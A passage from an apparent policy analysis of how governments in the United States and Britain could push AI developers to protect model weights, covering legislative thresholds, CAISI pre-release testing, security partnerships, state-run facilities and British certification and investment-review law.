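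The threshold would be hard to set. If Congress defined it by the computing used in training, a more efficient method could soon produce equally dangerous models below the line. If Congress used tests of what a model can do, the developer would not learn that the law applied until the weights existed. A law could leave the threshold to an agency and require basic protections from the start of any very large training run. Companies would object to giving an agency that much discretion, and they could cite the Anthropic case as a recent example of how officials may use it.

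### Voluntary agreements and government help

Voluntary arrangements have attracted the most companies because they require the least. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release, joining Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic took part even while it was suing the Pentagon. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, and that developers sometimes give it versions with weakened safeguards so that it can look for dangerous abilities.

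These tests measure what a model can do and how easily users can get round its safeguards, but not whether an employee could steal the weights. The centre also has no permanent legal standing. Its director, Collin Burns, lost the job four days after his appointment because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. A company might hesitate to reveal its weaknesses to a body whose leadership can change over a political dispute.

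CSET proposes that government agencies help companies with security, much as in the partnerships that NSPM-11 ordered, and that companies report attacks to the agencies in return. Much of this needs no new legislation, but the 2015 law that supports sharing threat information between companies and government was due to expire in December 2026, and the Chamber of Commerce was urging Congress to extend it to 2035.

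Government security help, such as warnings from the National Security Agency, may be worth more to a careful developer than the contract, since no one else can provide it. But careless developers can decline the help, just as they can ignore voluntary guidance, so officials would probably learn least about the companies they are most worried about. The government could share its best intelligence only with companies that accept an outside inspection, which would give them a reason to agree to one even if no law required it.

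### State-run facilities

The government could also offer high-security sites, such as those being considered in the NSPM-11 roadmap, and let developers train or store their most sensitive models there. If the sites came with power and chips that companies could not easily get elsewhere, the government would not have to force anyone to use them. For a developer short of computing power, access to such a site could be a much larger S than any contract on offer.

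Copies that serve the public would still be outside the site. The government would need a law to make the site compulsory, and would then have to decide which companies deserved the computing power.

### How Britain does it

Britain's Ministry of Defence relies on contracts too. Its Defence Cyber Certification, introduced in 2025, has four levels, and independent assessors check suppliers against the ministry's cybersecurity standard. IASME, which also administers the Cyber Essentials certificate, runs the scheme. A supplier that will keep material classified SECRET or above on its own premises needs a Facility Security Clearance, formerly known as List X, and must have a sponsor to get one, as in the United States.

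Neither scheme applies to a developer that sells nothing to the ministry. The British defence budget is less than a tenth of the American one, so V is even smaller in Britain. An American developer would therefore have little reason to rebuild its training cluster to win British work. Britain would probably gain more by accepting a good American standard than by writing a separate one for the same few companies.

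British law on ownership covers more companies than the ministry's contracts do. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer that wants more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company working in one of 17 sensitive fields, including AI, generally has to notify the government and wait for approval, whether or not the company does defence work. Ministers can attach conditions to the purchase, including security measures. American officials have a comparable power to review foreign investments through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. Both powers depend on a deal taking place, so they don't help if a developer protects its weights badly but sells no shares.
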